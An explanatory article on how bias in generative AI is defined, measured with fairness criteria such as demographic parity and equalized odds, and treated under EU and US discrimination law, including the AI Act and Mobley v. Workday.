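# Bias, fairness and legal compliance in generative AI: the frameworks scholars have proposed

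## Bias, fairness and discrimination in generative AI

Generative AI models produce new content, mainly text and images, after learning patterns from very large collections of human work. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, answer questions, draft letters and summarise documents, while text-to-image models draw what a user describes. Employers, banks and public offices use such models in work that affects people's prospects, and the output can vary with the race, sex, age or religion of the person it concerns. Computer scientists and lawyers have responded by proposing frameworks that set out what counts as bias, how to measure it and who must act on the result.

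In this field "bias" often has a neutral sense. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some people, groups or objects compared with others. By that definition every working classifier is biased, because it gives different things different labels. Other writers, such as Wei, Kumar and Zhang (2025) in *Addressing Bias in Generative AI*, use the word for systematic errors or distortions that lead to favouritism. The ISO/IEC definition suits generated content better, because an error presupposes a correct answer, and for much generated text nobody can say what the correct answer is.

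Fairness is a standard people use to judge a difference. ISO/IEC deliberately left the term undefined because views of what is fair vary across cultures, generations and political opinions. Discrimination is a legal finding that a court or regulator makes by applying a statute to facts.

A ranking can be biased and arguably unfair but still lawful. In an example from the same technical report, a résumé-screening program favours years of continuous service. It ranks carers who return to work after a break below other candidates, so it is biased. An employer who regards unbroken experience as merit will call the ranking fair, a parent returning after five years will not, and no measurement can settle their disagreement. A court would ask whether the rule disadvantages people who share a protected characteristic, meaning a trait on the basis of which the law forbids unequal treatment. Many statutes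 protect sex but not caring responsibilities as such, so the case would depend on whether more women than men have such breaks and whether the employer can justify the rule.

The two central legal concepts are direct and indirect discrimination, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), on race and ethnic origin, contains typical European definitions of both. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The closest US doctrine is disparate treatment, which American courts tie to intent. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The closest US doctrine is disparate impact, and the textbook chapter *Understanding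 United States anti-discrimination law* describes its three steps. The plaintiff first shows a disproportionate difference in selection rates. The employer then offers a business justification, and the plaintiff may answer with a less discriminatory practice that would achieve the same aims.

Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, the US federal employment discrimination statute, and no agency can repeal it, as the law firm Ogletree points out. But it has recently lost much of its federal backing. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, and the National Law Review lists other departments that followed in 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's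 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Allocative and representational harm

Researchers also sort biases by the harm they cause. An allocative harm denies a person or group a job, loan, service or other resource. A representational harm comes from the portrayal itself, when a model's output stereotypes, demeans, misdescribes or leaves out a group.

The same output can cause both representational and allocative harm. Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, recount an investigation in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation for a Kelly and a Joseph. The letters described Kelly as warm and amiable and Joseph as a natural leader and role model. This difference is a representational harm even if nobody sends the letters. If a committee gives Joseph a post because his letter shows more leadership, Kelly also suffers an allocative harm. *Aspirational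 Affordances of AI* (2025) likewise describes how a system that associates leadership with men makes women less visible among leaders and contributes to unfair hiring.

In images, representational harm is easier to find than allocative harm. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, use a request for a picture of a "traditional" wedding as an example of a prompt that calls for a value-laden depiction. A model that always draws the weddings of one culture leaves the others out. US housing law suggests an example of allocative harm. It bans advertisements that indicate a discriminatory preference, including through the selection of actors. A landlord who fills a brochure with generated pictures of white tenants may deter other people from applying and so keep them from getting a home.

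Representational harm needs finer distinctions, because a word like "stereotype" covers too much to measure. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, borrow from the philosophy of language the difference between an act of speech and its consequences. Asking for the salt is an act; the salt's arrival is a consequence. In the same way they separate what a system does in producing a sentence from the harm, which they locate in the entrenchment of a social hierarchy. They then distinguish the acts:

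- Stereotyping treats a trait as a mark of the genuine group member, as in the claim that gay men are not very masculine.
- Demeaning sets a group apart as lesser without making the trait a test of membership, as in the claim that bisexual people are "messed up".
- Erasure flattens real differences, as in the claim that bisexuality does not exist.

On this account, a stereotype can be flattering, such as the myth of the "model minority", so a filter that detects only hostile language will miss some of the harm. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) adds another type of harm, in which a system assigns people to categories and gives them no way to correct the assignment.

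Some of these harms are visible in a single output, while others appear only across many. Engelmann and Susser cite the labelling of a person of a particular race as an animal, which is harmful even once. By contrast, no one would object to a single letter that calls Kelly warm. The harm appears only when many letters use "warm" for women and "leader" for men. Quality-of-service harm is a mixed category. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, describes it as the result of optimising a system for one group so that it performs poorly for others.

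Discrimination law developed mainly to address allocation, meaning access to work, education, housing and credit. The closest equivalent to a representational wrong in the European directive is harassment, which covers unwanted conduct related to race that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. Whether a chatbot's output can amount to harassment is a separate legal question.

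### Five criteria of fairness

Researchers developed the classical fairness criteria for classifiers, models that choose among fixed labels such as "invite" and "reject". In the formulas, A is the protected characteristic, with values 0 and 1 for two groups, and X is the other information about a person. Y is the true outcome, for instance whether an applicant is qualified (1) or not (0), and Ŷ is the model's decision, with 1 for an invitation. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability that a person in group 0 is invited.

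The simplest idea is to hide the characteristic. Fairness through unawareness requires only that the decision make no explicit use of A:

Ŷ = f(X)

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use an imaginary car insurer to show that removing race from the data does not guarantee fair prices. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race but sets prices by car colour will overcharge them. In a linear version of the example, including race in the calculation corrects the price, so the unfairness comes from leaving it out. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note more generally that other features often contain "redundant encodings" of a protected characteristic. On a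 résumé, for example, a first name or a women's college can reveal such a characteristic.

Group fairness criteria instead require some rate to be equal across groups. Demographic parity equalises the rate of selection:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The true outcome Y does not appear in this formula, and Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like:

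P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Qualified applicants must have the same chance of an invitation whichever group they belong to (equal true positive rates), and the same must hold among unqualified applicants (equal false positive rates). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for qualified applicants.

In an invented example, two programs screen 200 job applicants, 100 from each of two groups. One group has more qualified applicants than the other.

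| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Parity screener: qualified people invited | 36 (60%) | 12 (40%) |
| Parity screener: unqualified people invited | 4 (10%) | 28 (40%) |
| Parity screener: all invitations | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Odds screener: qualified people invited | 36 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Odds screener: unqualified people invited | 4 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
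| Odds screener: all invitations | 40 (40%) | 25 (25%) |

The parity screener invites 40% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. It fails equalized odds because the groups differ in both their true positive rates (60% and 40%) and their false positive rates (10% and 40%). In group 1, qualified and unqualified people have the same 40% chance of an invitation. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice when a developer has little training data on one group. The odds screener treats equally qualified people alike but fails demographic parity, because it invites 40% of one group and 25% of the other. Its impact ratio, the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 0.625. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

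A more accurate program would not remove the conflict. If a share q of a group is qualified, and a screener invites a fraction t of the qualified and f of the unqualified, its selection rate for that group is f + (t − f)q. If q differs between groups but t and f are the same, the selection rates can match only if t equals f, which means the screener ignores qualification. Even a perfect screener would invite the 60 qualified people in one group and the 30 in the other.

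This seems to favour equalized odds, but only if Y, the recorded outcome, is reliable. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where the police make more arrests in the districts they patrol more heavily. A fairness criterion that treats arrests as an accurate record of crime will not correct this bias. An employer who uses past managers' ratings to define a good hire runs the same risk.

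Individual fairness drops group averages and compares persons. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that a classifier treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two people, M(x) is the set of probabilities the classifier gives to each outcome for x, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. If the distance d between two applicants is 0.05, then with the simplest choice of D their chances of an invitation may differ by at most five percentage points. The difficulty is in defining d, because someone has to decide which differences between applicants matter for the job. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation making that decision and opening it to public dispute.

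Counterfactual fairness, the proposal of Kusner and colleagues, asks whether the same person would have met the same decision as a member of another group:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ(a′) is the decision that would have been made if this person's characteristic had been a′ instead of a. To compute it, an analyst first infers hidden background factors, such as a driver's aggressiveness, from what is known about the person. The analyst then changes the characteristic, updates everything it affects, and works out the decision again. In the car insurance example, changing the driver's race changes the likely colour of the car and therefore the price, even though the driver is no more dangerous, so the colour-based price fails the test.

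A popular reading of counterfactual fairness is simpler than the original definition. In a loan example, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) changes race or gender and holds all other attributes constant. The original definition holds constant only what the protected characteristic does not cause. The difference matters for anyone who tests a résumé screener by swapping the applicant's name, because someone who had lived as a member of another group might also have gone to a different school and had a different first job. The original definition is harder to apply because it needs a causal model, and data alone cannot identify the right one. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, argues that for any predictor with equal selection rates, an adversary can find a causal account that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually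 unfair.

### From classifying to generating

Except for unawareness, which restricts only the inputs, these formulas require a decision that can be counted, and a generative model often makes none. Instead of choosing one label from a short list, as a classifier does, it produces open-ended text or images that may differ between runs on the same request. Chu and colleagues observe that the usual group measures rely on class labels and the number of people who receive each, which a letter of recommendation does not supply. Often there is also no true outcome Y, because no single letter about Kelly is the correct one. The output may not decide anything by itself either. A recruiter may combine the model's summary with an impression from the interview, so a difference in wording may disappear or grow before it affects the applicant. And while a credit model describes people only as borrowers,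 one chatbot may describe them as patients, parents, migrants or believers, depending on who asks and why. Some scholars conclude that the classical criteria cannot extend to general-purpose models, which people can use for tasks their makers never specified.

Complying with the law, and proving it, therefore takes several steps. The first is to identify a legal duty, such as the ban on indirect discrimination in hiring. A fairness measure turns the duty into a quantity, such as the difference in how often letters for women and for men mention leadership. A test then measures that quantity for a particular model under stated conditions. If the value is too high, the next step is to correct the training data, the model's instructions or the human review. Records and audit results then allow a regulator or court to check the work. Different parties handle different steps. The provider, who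 develops the model and places it on the market, can retrain it, while the deployer, such as an employer who uses it to hire, sees which applicants get the jobs.

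## How discrimination law applies to generated text and images

Discrimination law deals mainly with decisions in areas such as work, housing and credit. A person who wants to sue over generated text or images must therefore show either that the output led to a decision the law covers or that the output is itself unlawful.

*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) examines two kinds of harm under EU law: demeaning and abusive content, which can occur in a single output, and inadequate representation, which appears only across many. A German civil rights group found demeaning content when it gave the prompt "Muslims are…" to Luminous, a language model from Aleph Alpha, and got back "the enemies of humanity". The Washington Post found inadequate representation in 2023, when it asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for images of a person receiving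 social services and got only non-white people, although 63% of Americans on food stamps were white. A claimant can prove demeaning content with a screenshot, but needs statistics from repeated prompts to prove inadequate representation.

Hacker and colleagues also sort the same material into three categories for legal purposes. Discriminatory content leads to a decision, such as refusing a loan, that disadvantages a member of a protected group. Harassment doesn't require such a decision. They classify content that fits neither type as a hard case, including unbalanced sets of pictures, non-inclusive language, harmful stereotypes and misclassification.

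### An insult from a chatbot

If an online shop's chatbot tells a customer that people of her ethnic origin should not be hired, direct discrimination seems the obvious claim, because the Court of Justice of the European Union has twice treated statements alone as discrimination. In *Feryn* (2008), a company director said publicly that the firm would not recruit immigrants. In a 2020 case, a lawyer said on the radio that he would not employ gay people, although he was not recruiting anyone at the time.

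Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from these judgments. The statement must relate to an employer's actual recruitment policy, it must have a decisive influence on hiring (or at least appear to, in the eyes of the group concerned), and it must be public. They argue that a private chat can meet the publicity condition, because the customer can infer that the bot tells other people the same thing. But a shop's sales bot lacks the required link to recruitment, since it has nothing to do with whom the shop employs and few customers would think otherwise. The same statement from a chatbot on the company's careers page would make a much stronger case.

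The chatbot's insult is not itself indirect discrimination, which requires an apparently neutral rule. Hacker and colleagues consider treating the whole chatbot as the neutral practice, much as a nightclub's decision to employ bouncers is neutral even if some bouncers turn people away because of their ethnicity. This would allow scrutiny of the system's overall effects. But the customer would still have to identify a disadvantage that the law recognises, and she bought her shoes on the same terms as everyone else.

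Harassment fits the case better. The insult is unwanted, concerns a protected characteristic and violates the customer's dignity. A hostile environment is harder to prove, since courts usually expect repeated acts. In 2009 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to find harassment where an employer had left xenophobic graffiti on a workplace toilet wall, because the slurs covered only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues answer that conversation is the core of a chatbot's service. They add that courts should presume the bot has made similar remarks to other users, unless the company proves the insult was an outlier.

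That presumption is reasonable for a model that produces insults in reply to ordinary prompts. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2, an open model from Meta, completed "a gay person is" negatively 70% of the time, while 80% of ChatGPT's completions at the time were positive or neutral. The presumption is harder to defend when a user has persistently prompted the model to produce an insult.

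The argument also depends on a statute that covers chatbots, and EU law covers them less fully than Hacker and colleagues' conclusion suggests. A publicly available chatbot is a service, but outside employment the EU directives forbid discrimination only on grounds of race, ethnic origin or sex, and the directive on sex excludes the content of media and advertising. The sentence about Muslims may, in Hacker and colleagues' view, amount to harassment. But the directives cover religion only at work, so a Muslim user of a public chatbot would have to rely on national law in a country that protects religion more broadly, such as Germany, or persuade a court that the insult was about ethnic origin.

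### Letters and summaries that feed a decision

A reference letter is closer to a decision. If Kelly and Joseph were departing employees with the same record, and their employer's chatbot wrote the letters that called her warm and him a natural leader, Kelly's claim would be for direct sex discrimination. She would need a man to compare herself with.

The directives accept a hypothetical comparator, meaning evidence of how the employer would have treated someone else, and a generative model is an unusually good source of such evidence. Kelly's lawyer can submit the same request a hundred times under her name and a hundred times under a man's. One pair of letters would prove little, because two letters for the same person also differ. Kelly would then have to persuade the court that "warm" is less favourable than "natural leader". According to Hacker and colleagues, the disadvantage can be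 non-material, so she might not have to prove that she lost a job because of the letter. The employer could not defend itself by showing that nobody had noticed the pattern, because intent is irrelevant in EU law.

When a model summarises CVs, a recruiter still reads the three lines about each applicant and chooses whom to interview. Hacker and colleagues accept that a generative system that sorts and evaluates applications can cause indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a statistical disadvantage that the employer cannot justify. A summary affects the decision less directly than a ranking does. If the summaries of older applicants leave out recent training, the recruiter may reject them for lacking it, or may open the full CV and find it. Applicants who sue the employer do not have to show whether the software or the recruiter caused the disadvantage if they challenge the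 whole procedure and compare who got interviews. A claim against the maker of the model would have to separate the model's effect from the recruiter's.

Rejected applicants also seldom see the summaries. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but if the employer refuses to disclose anything, a court may count that against it. The employer's own checks may miss discrimination too. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) uses case studies to show how a system can look unbiased enough to deploy and still discriminate.

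Some language models now make decisions without a recruiter. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer so that software can act on the top one. In cases that differed only in the person's stated gender, five of the six gave women significantly more favourable answers than men. The effect was small, at most 1.5 percentage points on average, and switching the gender changed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 top answers. But a man whose loan application gets a different answer when the stated gender is switched has an ideal comparator in the otherwise identical application from a woman.

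Havinga describes it as disparate treatment if a model is less likely to give a favourable answer for one gender and an application acts on that answer. In the EU, the natural claim would be direct discrimination. In the United States, the plaintiff would have to prove intent, and it is unclear whether a model's sensitivity to a stated gender would be enough.

### Pictures in which every surgeon is a man

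Suppose someone asks an image tool for a surgeon twenty times and gets twenty men. Women can still use the tool on the same terms as men. To claim direct discrimination, a woman would have to connect the pictures to a lost job or training place, and Hacker and colleagues expect that link to be too tenuous in most cases. A harassment claim would generally fail too, because the pictures are not hostile enough. The output is therefore lawful in most settings. According to *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025), the EU's AI Act has not changed this, and discriminatory content that the older legislation does not cover remains permitted.

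The setting can change the answer. If a hospital used the pictures of the twenty men in a recruitment brochure, the images would be public and, unlike the shop's chatbot, connected with its hiring. It is doubtful whether they would also count as a statement that women need not apply, whereas the director in *Feryn* explicitly said that his company would not hire immigrants.

If the claim got that far, the hospital might argue in its defence that most surgeons are men. Hacker and colleagues reject this defence because discrimination law exists partly to stop people from repeating historical biases just because they are customary. They would expect the developer at least to make reasonable efforts to diversify the output.

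It is less clear what the output should look like instead. Hacker and colleagues list several possible standards: equal numbers from each group, each group's share of the population or of the profession, a target that society has not yet reached, or random selection. An all-male set fails all of these in any country with women surgeons. The case is harder if 60% of a country's heart surgeons are white men and the tool draws white men 60% of the time. The output then matches the profession's makeup but fails the equal-numbers standard. Hacker and colleagues would rather technology aim for a more equitable picture than copy the present one, but they want policymakers to allow for differences between countries.

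They also suggest extending EU law to intangible harms. Their model is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools are unequal even if their buildings and teachers are equally good. They take from *Brown* only the idea that a court can recognise an injury without a tangible disadvantage, and do not equate an image tool's omissions with segregation. They concede that the law cannot demand full representation of every group in every picture, and that the present requirements filter out cases in which legal intervention would be inappropriate.

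Of the hard cases, misclassification is the closest to existing law. Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which Hacker and colleagues would treat as harassment. They would let other Black people sue too, based on a ruling that protected the mother of a disabled child from harassment over the child's disability. In 2021 a Frankfurt court found direct discrimination where the German railway's online shop made customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms", with no option for non-binary people. Yet in 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a savings bank to refer to a woman by the masculine word for "customer", because the masculine form was ordinarily understood to include everyone. That reasoning may no longer hold if usage changes, and a chatbot used by millions of people could help change usage.

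### Why EU courts set no threshold

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call the European approach "contextual equality". Legislators wrote the directives in general terms so that different member states could apply them, and left the details to judges, who decide in each case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how serious the harm is and which evidence to admit. A gap between groups that is lawful in one setting may be unlawful in another, depending on the type of harm, whether it falls on a minority and whether it reflects a systemic injustice in that country.

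In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that workers needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. 77.4% of men but only 68.9% of women met the condition. The court thought that this gap did not, on the face of it, look considerable, but added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. Because this standard sets no fixed ratio, a program that checks for one cannot apply it.

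A developer who writes a metric and a threshold into an automated testing tool makes a choice that EU law reserves for a judge. Wachter and colleagues defend judges' flexibility, but they also warn that it favours would-be discriminators, who can pick whichever metric makes their system look fair. Courts have also relied on people noticing that something was wrong, but someone an algorithm has passed over may never suspect it.

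Their remedy is a standard piece of evidence, not a standard verdict. They propose a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. An analyst takes people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as qualifications, and compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted. A disparity exists if the share of the rejected is larger. The two invented screening programs described earlier illustrate it:

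| | Group 1 among the rejected | Group 1 among the invited |
|---|---|---|
| Odds screener, all applicants | 75 of 135 (56%) | 25 of 65 (38%) |
| Odds screener, qualified applicants | 12 of 36 (33%) | 18 of 54 (33%) |
| Parity screener, all applicants | 60 of 120 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Parity screener, qualified applicants | 18 of 42 (43%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |

Among all applicants, only the odds screener shows a disparity, while among qualified applicants, only the parity screener does. The answer therefore depends on whether qualification, as the employer defines it, is a legitimate basis for comparison, and Wachter and colleagues leave that kind of question to the judge. The statistic also requires a group of people whom someone has accepted or rejected, so it suits the CV summaries better than the reference letters and does not fit the surgeons at all.

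Statistical accuracy is not a complete defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a Belgian consumer association challenged insurance premiums that differed by sex. The EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services banned such premiums, but it let member states keep them where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice struck down this exemption without finding the data wrong. Because the exemption had no time limit, it could defeat the directive's aim of equal premiums indefinitely, contrary to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Insurers had until 21 December 2012 to change their prices. After that, a young woman taking out a new policy paid as much for car insurance as a young man with the same car and record, even if women like her had fewer accidents.

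The judgment concerned the open use of sex to set prices, under a directive that had already adopted the principle of equal premiums. It does not ban statistical generalisation in itself, but it removes a defence that providers might raise. If a language model prepared insurance quotes that charged men more because men in its data had more accidents, the insurer could not escape liability by proving the pattern true. The judgment applies less directly to the pictures of surgeons, because they do not set a price for anyone.

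### The American statutes

US federal law proceeds by domain. Each of the main statutes covers particular kinds of dealings and lists its own protected characteristics:

| Statute | Domain | Protected characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment | Age, from 40 |
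| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment, public services, businesses open to the public | Disability |
| Fair Housing Act | Sale, rental, financing and advertising of homes | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status, national origin |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Programmes that receive federal money | Race, colour, national origin |

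Most chatbot requests fall outside these domains. Housing advertisements, such as the landlord's brochure described earlier, and harassment at work are exceptions. A worker whose employer supplies an abusive AI assistant could sue under Title VII, but she would have to show that the abuse was severe or pervasive enough to alter her working conditions. Free speech protections in the US further limit what discrimination law can reach, and Hacker and colleagues note that US law forbids fewer kinds of speech than the laws of many European states do.

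Within a covered domain, a plaintiff who cannot prove intent can still claim disparate impact. Such a claim has three steps, modeled on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. First, Title VII now requires the plaintiff to tie the disparity to a particular practice, which in *Griggs* was the diploma rule. Census figures showed that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, an impact ratio of 0.35. Second, the employer must justify the practice as related to the job. Duke Power failed to do so because it had never studied whether people with diplomas did the work better. Third, an employer that can justify its practice must still answer any less discriminatory alternative the plaintiff proposes.

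An employer's use of CV summaries can be tested at every one of these steps. The practice is the use of the tool, the disparity appears in interview rates, and the alternative might be a different model or a reworded instruction. A claim over Kelly's letter fails at the first step, because the letter selects nobody. If she could show that employers who received such letters hired fewer women, she would have a disparity, but those employers might never have used the chatbot. The surgeons example involves neither applicants nor a selection rate.

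### The missing baseline

Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that discrimination law has a deeper problem with generative AI than gaps in coverage. In their view, courts identify discrimination by comparing the challenged practice with a non-discriminatory alternative. If a bank rejects applicants from one neighbourhood, the court can picture the same bank without that rule. Generative models learn from an internet that is mostly English-language and Western, so the majority's outlook becomes their default, and no neutral version exists for comparison. Claimants also cannot isolate the offending criterion, as they could with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, because none of a language model's billions of parameters is a rule about women. Fine-tuning, they add, adjusts the output without changing the underlying default. They conclude that the law must regulate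 how companies build models, including the choice of training data.

The objection is weaker when a model makes decisions about people than when it depicts them. Title VII allows a plaintiff to treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, so she need not identify which parameter caused the disparity. She also does not always need an ideal model as a baseline, because she can compare how the same model treats two people. Some of Abiri and Towfigh's own evidence uses a baseline from medicine rather than from a model. They cite a study in which medical AI systems referred LGBTQIA+ patients for mental health evaluation at six to seven times the clinical rate.

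Depictions are different because a court must decide what share of women to expect before it can call a set of generated surgeons skewed, unless the set leaves women out entirely. The statutes do not specify this share, and Hacker and colleagues' competing standards show how much room for disagreement that leaves. Abiri and Towfigh identify a real limit of litigation here, but regulating the training data would not remove it, because a regulator who prescribed balanced data would have to make the same choice.

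### Who is liable

When a company deploys another company's model, EU discrimination law mainly holds the deployer responsible. Liability is strict, so the claimant does not have to prove fault. Hacker and colleagues compare the deployer's responsibility to an employer's responsibility for its staff, and cite the old principle that whoever benefits from a tool must bear its burdens.

They would also hold the provider liable, jointly and severally with the deployer. The victim could then sue either company for the whole sum, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other according to their contract or their degree of fault. Their main argument is about incentives, because the cause often lies in training data or human feedback, which the provider controls and the deployer cannot change. Victims such as Kelly would also not have to find out whether the model or the employer's instructions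 to it caused the problem.

Providers of general-purpose models bear the cost. They may have to pay for the results of instructions they never saw, and they recover nothing if the deployer has gone bankrupt. German law on personality rights is milder. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it had failed to take reasonable measures, and that its duty to act began when it learned of the problem. That rule protects providers from liability for problems they do not know about, but the first victim has no remedy.

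In the United States, the main test of a vendor's liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Title VII and the related employment statutes cover an employer's agents. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court accepted Workday could plausibly be an agent because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had also argued that the statutes applied to Workday.

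In 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* quotes the common question as whether Workday's recommendation system "has a disparate impact on applicants over forty". In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, a position two federal appeals courts had taken, HR Dive reports. It also cited *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ruling that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Lin held that *Loper Bright* did not apply, and in March she let the disparate impact claims continue, according to Mealey's' *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026).

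On 22 June 2026 Lin granted part of a further motion to dismiss but kept the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday had objected that California law does not protect people who live and apply for jobs outside the state. Lin ruled that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct "from its California headquarters" (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). If that reading survives, a vendor based in California could face claims under the state's law from applicants across the country. On 6 July Lin also refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

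These rulings decide what the plaintiffs may try to prove, not whether the software discriminates. The agency theory is also limited because it relied heavily on how much of the screening Workday's software did by itself. A company that only supplies the language model a recruiter uses to summarise CVs has taken over much less of the employer's task, so an applicant would find it harder to argue that it was the employer's agent, even if the summary was the reason she got no interview.

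## Rules on bias written for AI systems

Courts usually apply discrimination law to an AI system only after someone has suffered a disadvantage, noticed it and sued. The European Union, China, and several American states and cities have added rules specifically for AI systems. Many of these rules require developers or users to look for bias in advance. A fairness measure helps a company comply with such a rule only if it measures what the rule requires. As of December 2026, most of the rules require an examination, a document or a notice. New York City requires a particular statistic, and only China sets a pass mark.

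### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main rules on bias to high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for listed sensitive purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and AI built into certain regulated products. A tool that summarises CVs for recruiters would normally count as high-risk, because the list covers systems meant to filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human decision, but never those that profile people, and a tool that assesses applicants' strengths in its summaries is probably profiling them.

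Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

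If a company trains a CV-screening tool on past applicants for engineering jobs, 15% of them women, Article 10 obliges it to consider whether that share will make the tool undervalue women. The article does not specify whether 15% is representative enough, or whether to compare it with the share of women among engineers, graduates or the whole workforce. Hacker and colleagues encountered the same problem of choosing a baseline for generated pictures of a profession.

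Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, deals with bias only in systems that keep learning after their release. Providers must reduce as far as possible the risk that these systems' biased outputs influence their later inputs. Without this safeguard, a CV tool that ranks women lower could lead recruiters to hire fewer of them, then learn from those hires to rank women lower still.

The Act does not specify a bias metric, but it requires a provider's technical documentation to record the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, along with dated and signed test reports. The provider therefore chooses its own measure, and Wachter and colleagues' warning that a company can pick whichever one makes its system look best applies here too. Outsiders can examine this choice as a safeguard, because market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and Article 77 gives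 public bodies that protect fundamental rights a way to obtain it. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) is a guide for national equality bodies that want to use the Act in this way.

Article 10 is poorly suited to large language models. A company that builds a CV tool on another firm's model usually cannot inspect the text the model was trained on. For systems developed without training a model, the article covers only the testing data, but it is unclear whether this limit applies to a company that only writes instructions for an existing model. Employers can also take on a provider's duties without meaning to, because Article 25 assigns those duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruiter who pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten may be doing this.

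Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it for one of the listed sensitive uses. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups risk, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

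The article does not require deployers to compare outcomes between groups, and an ordinary private employer that screens CVs does not have to do the assessment at all. Two human rights organisations have set a more demanding standard in a guide described in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). They ask deployers to involve people the system may affect, or their proxies, and to be open with the public about the process.

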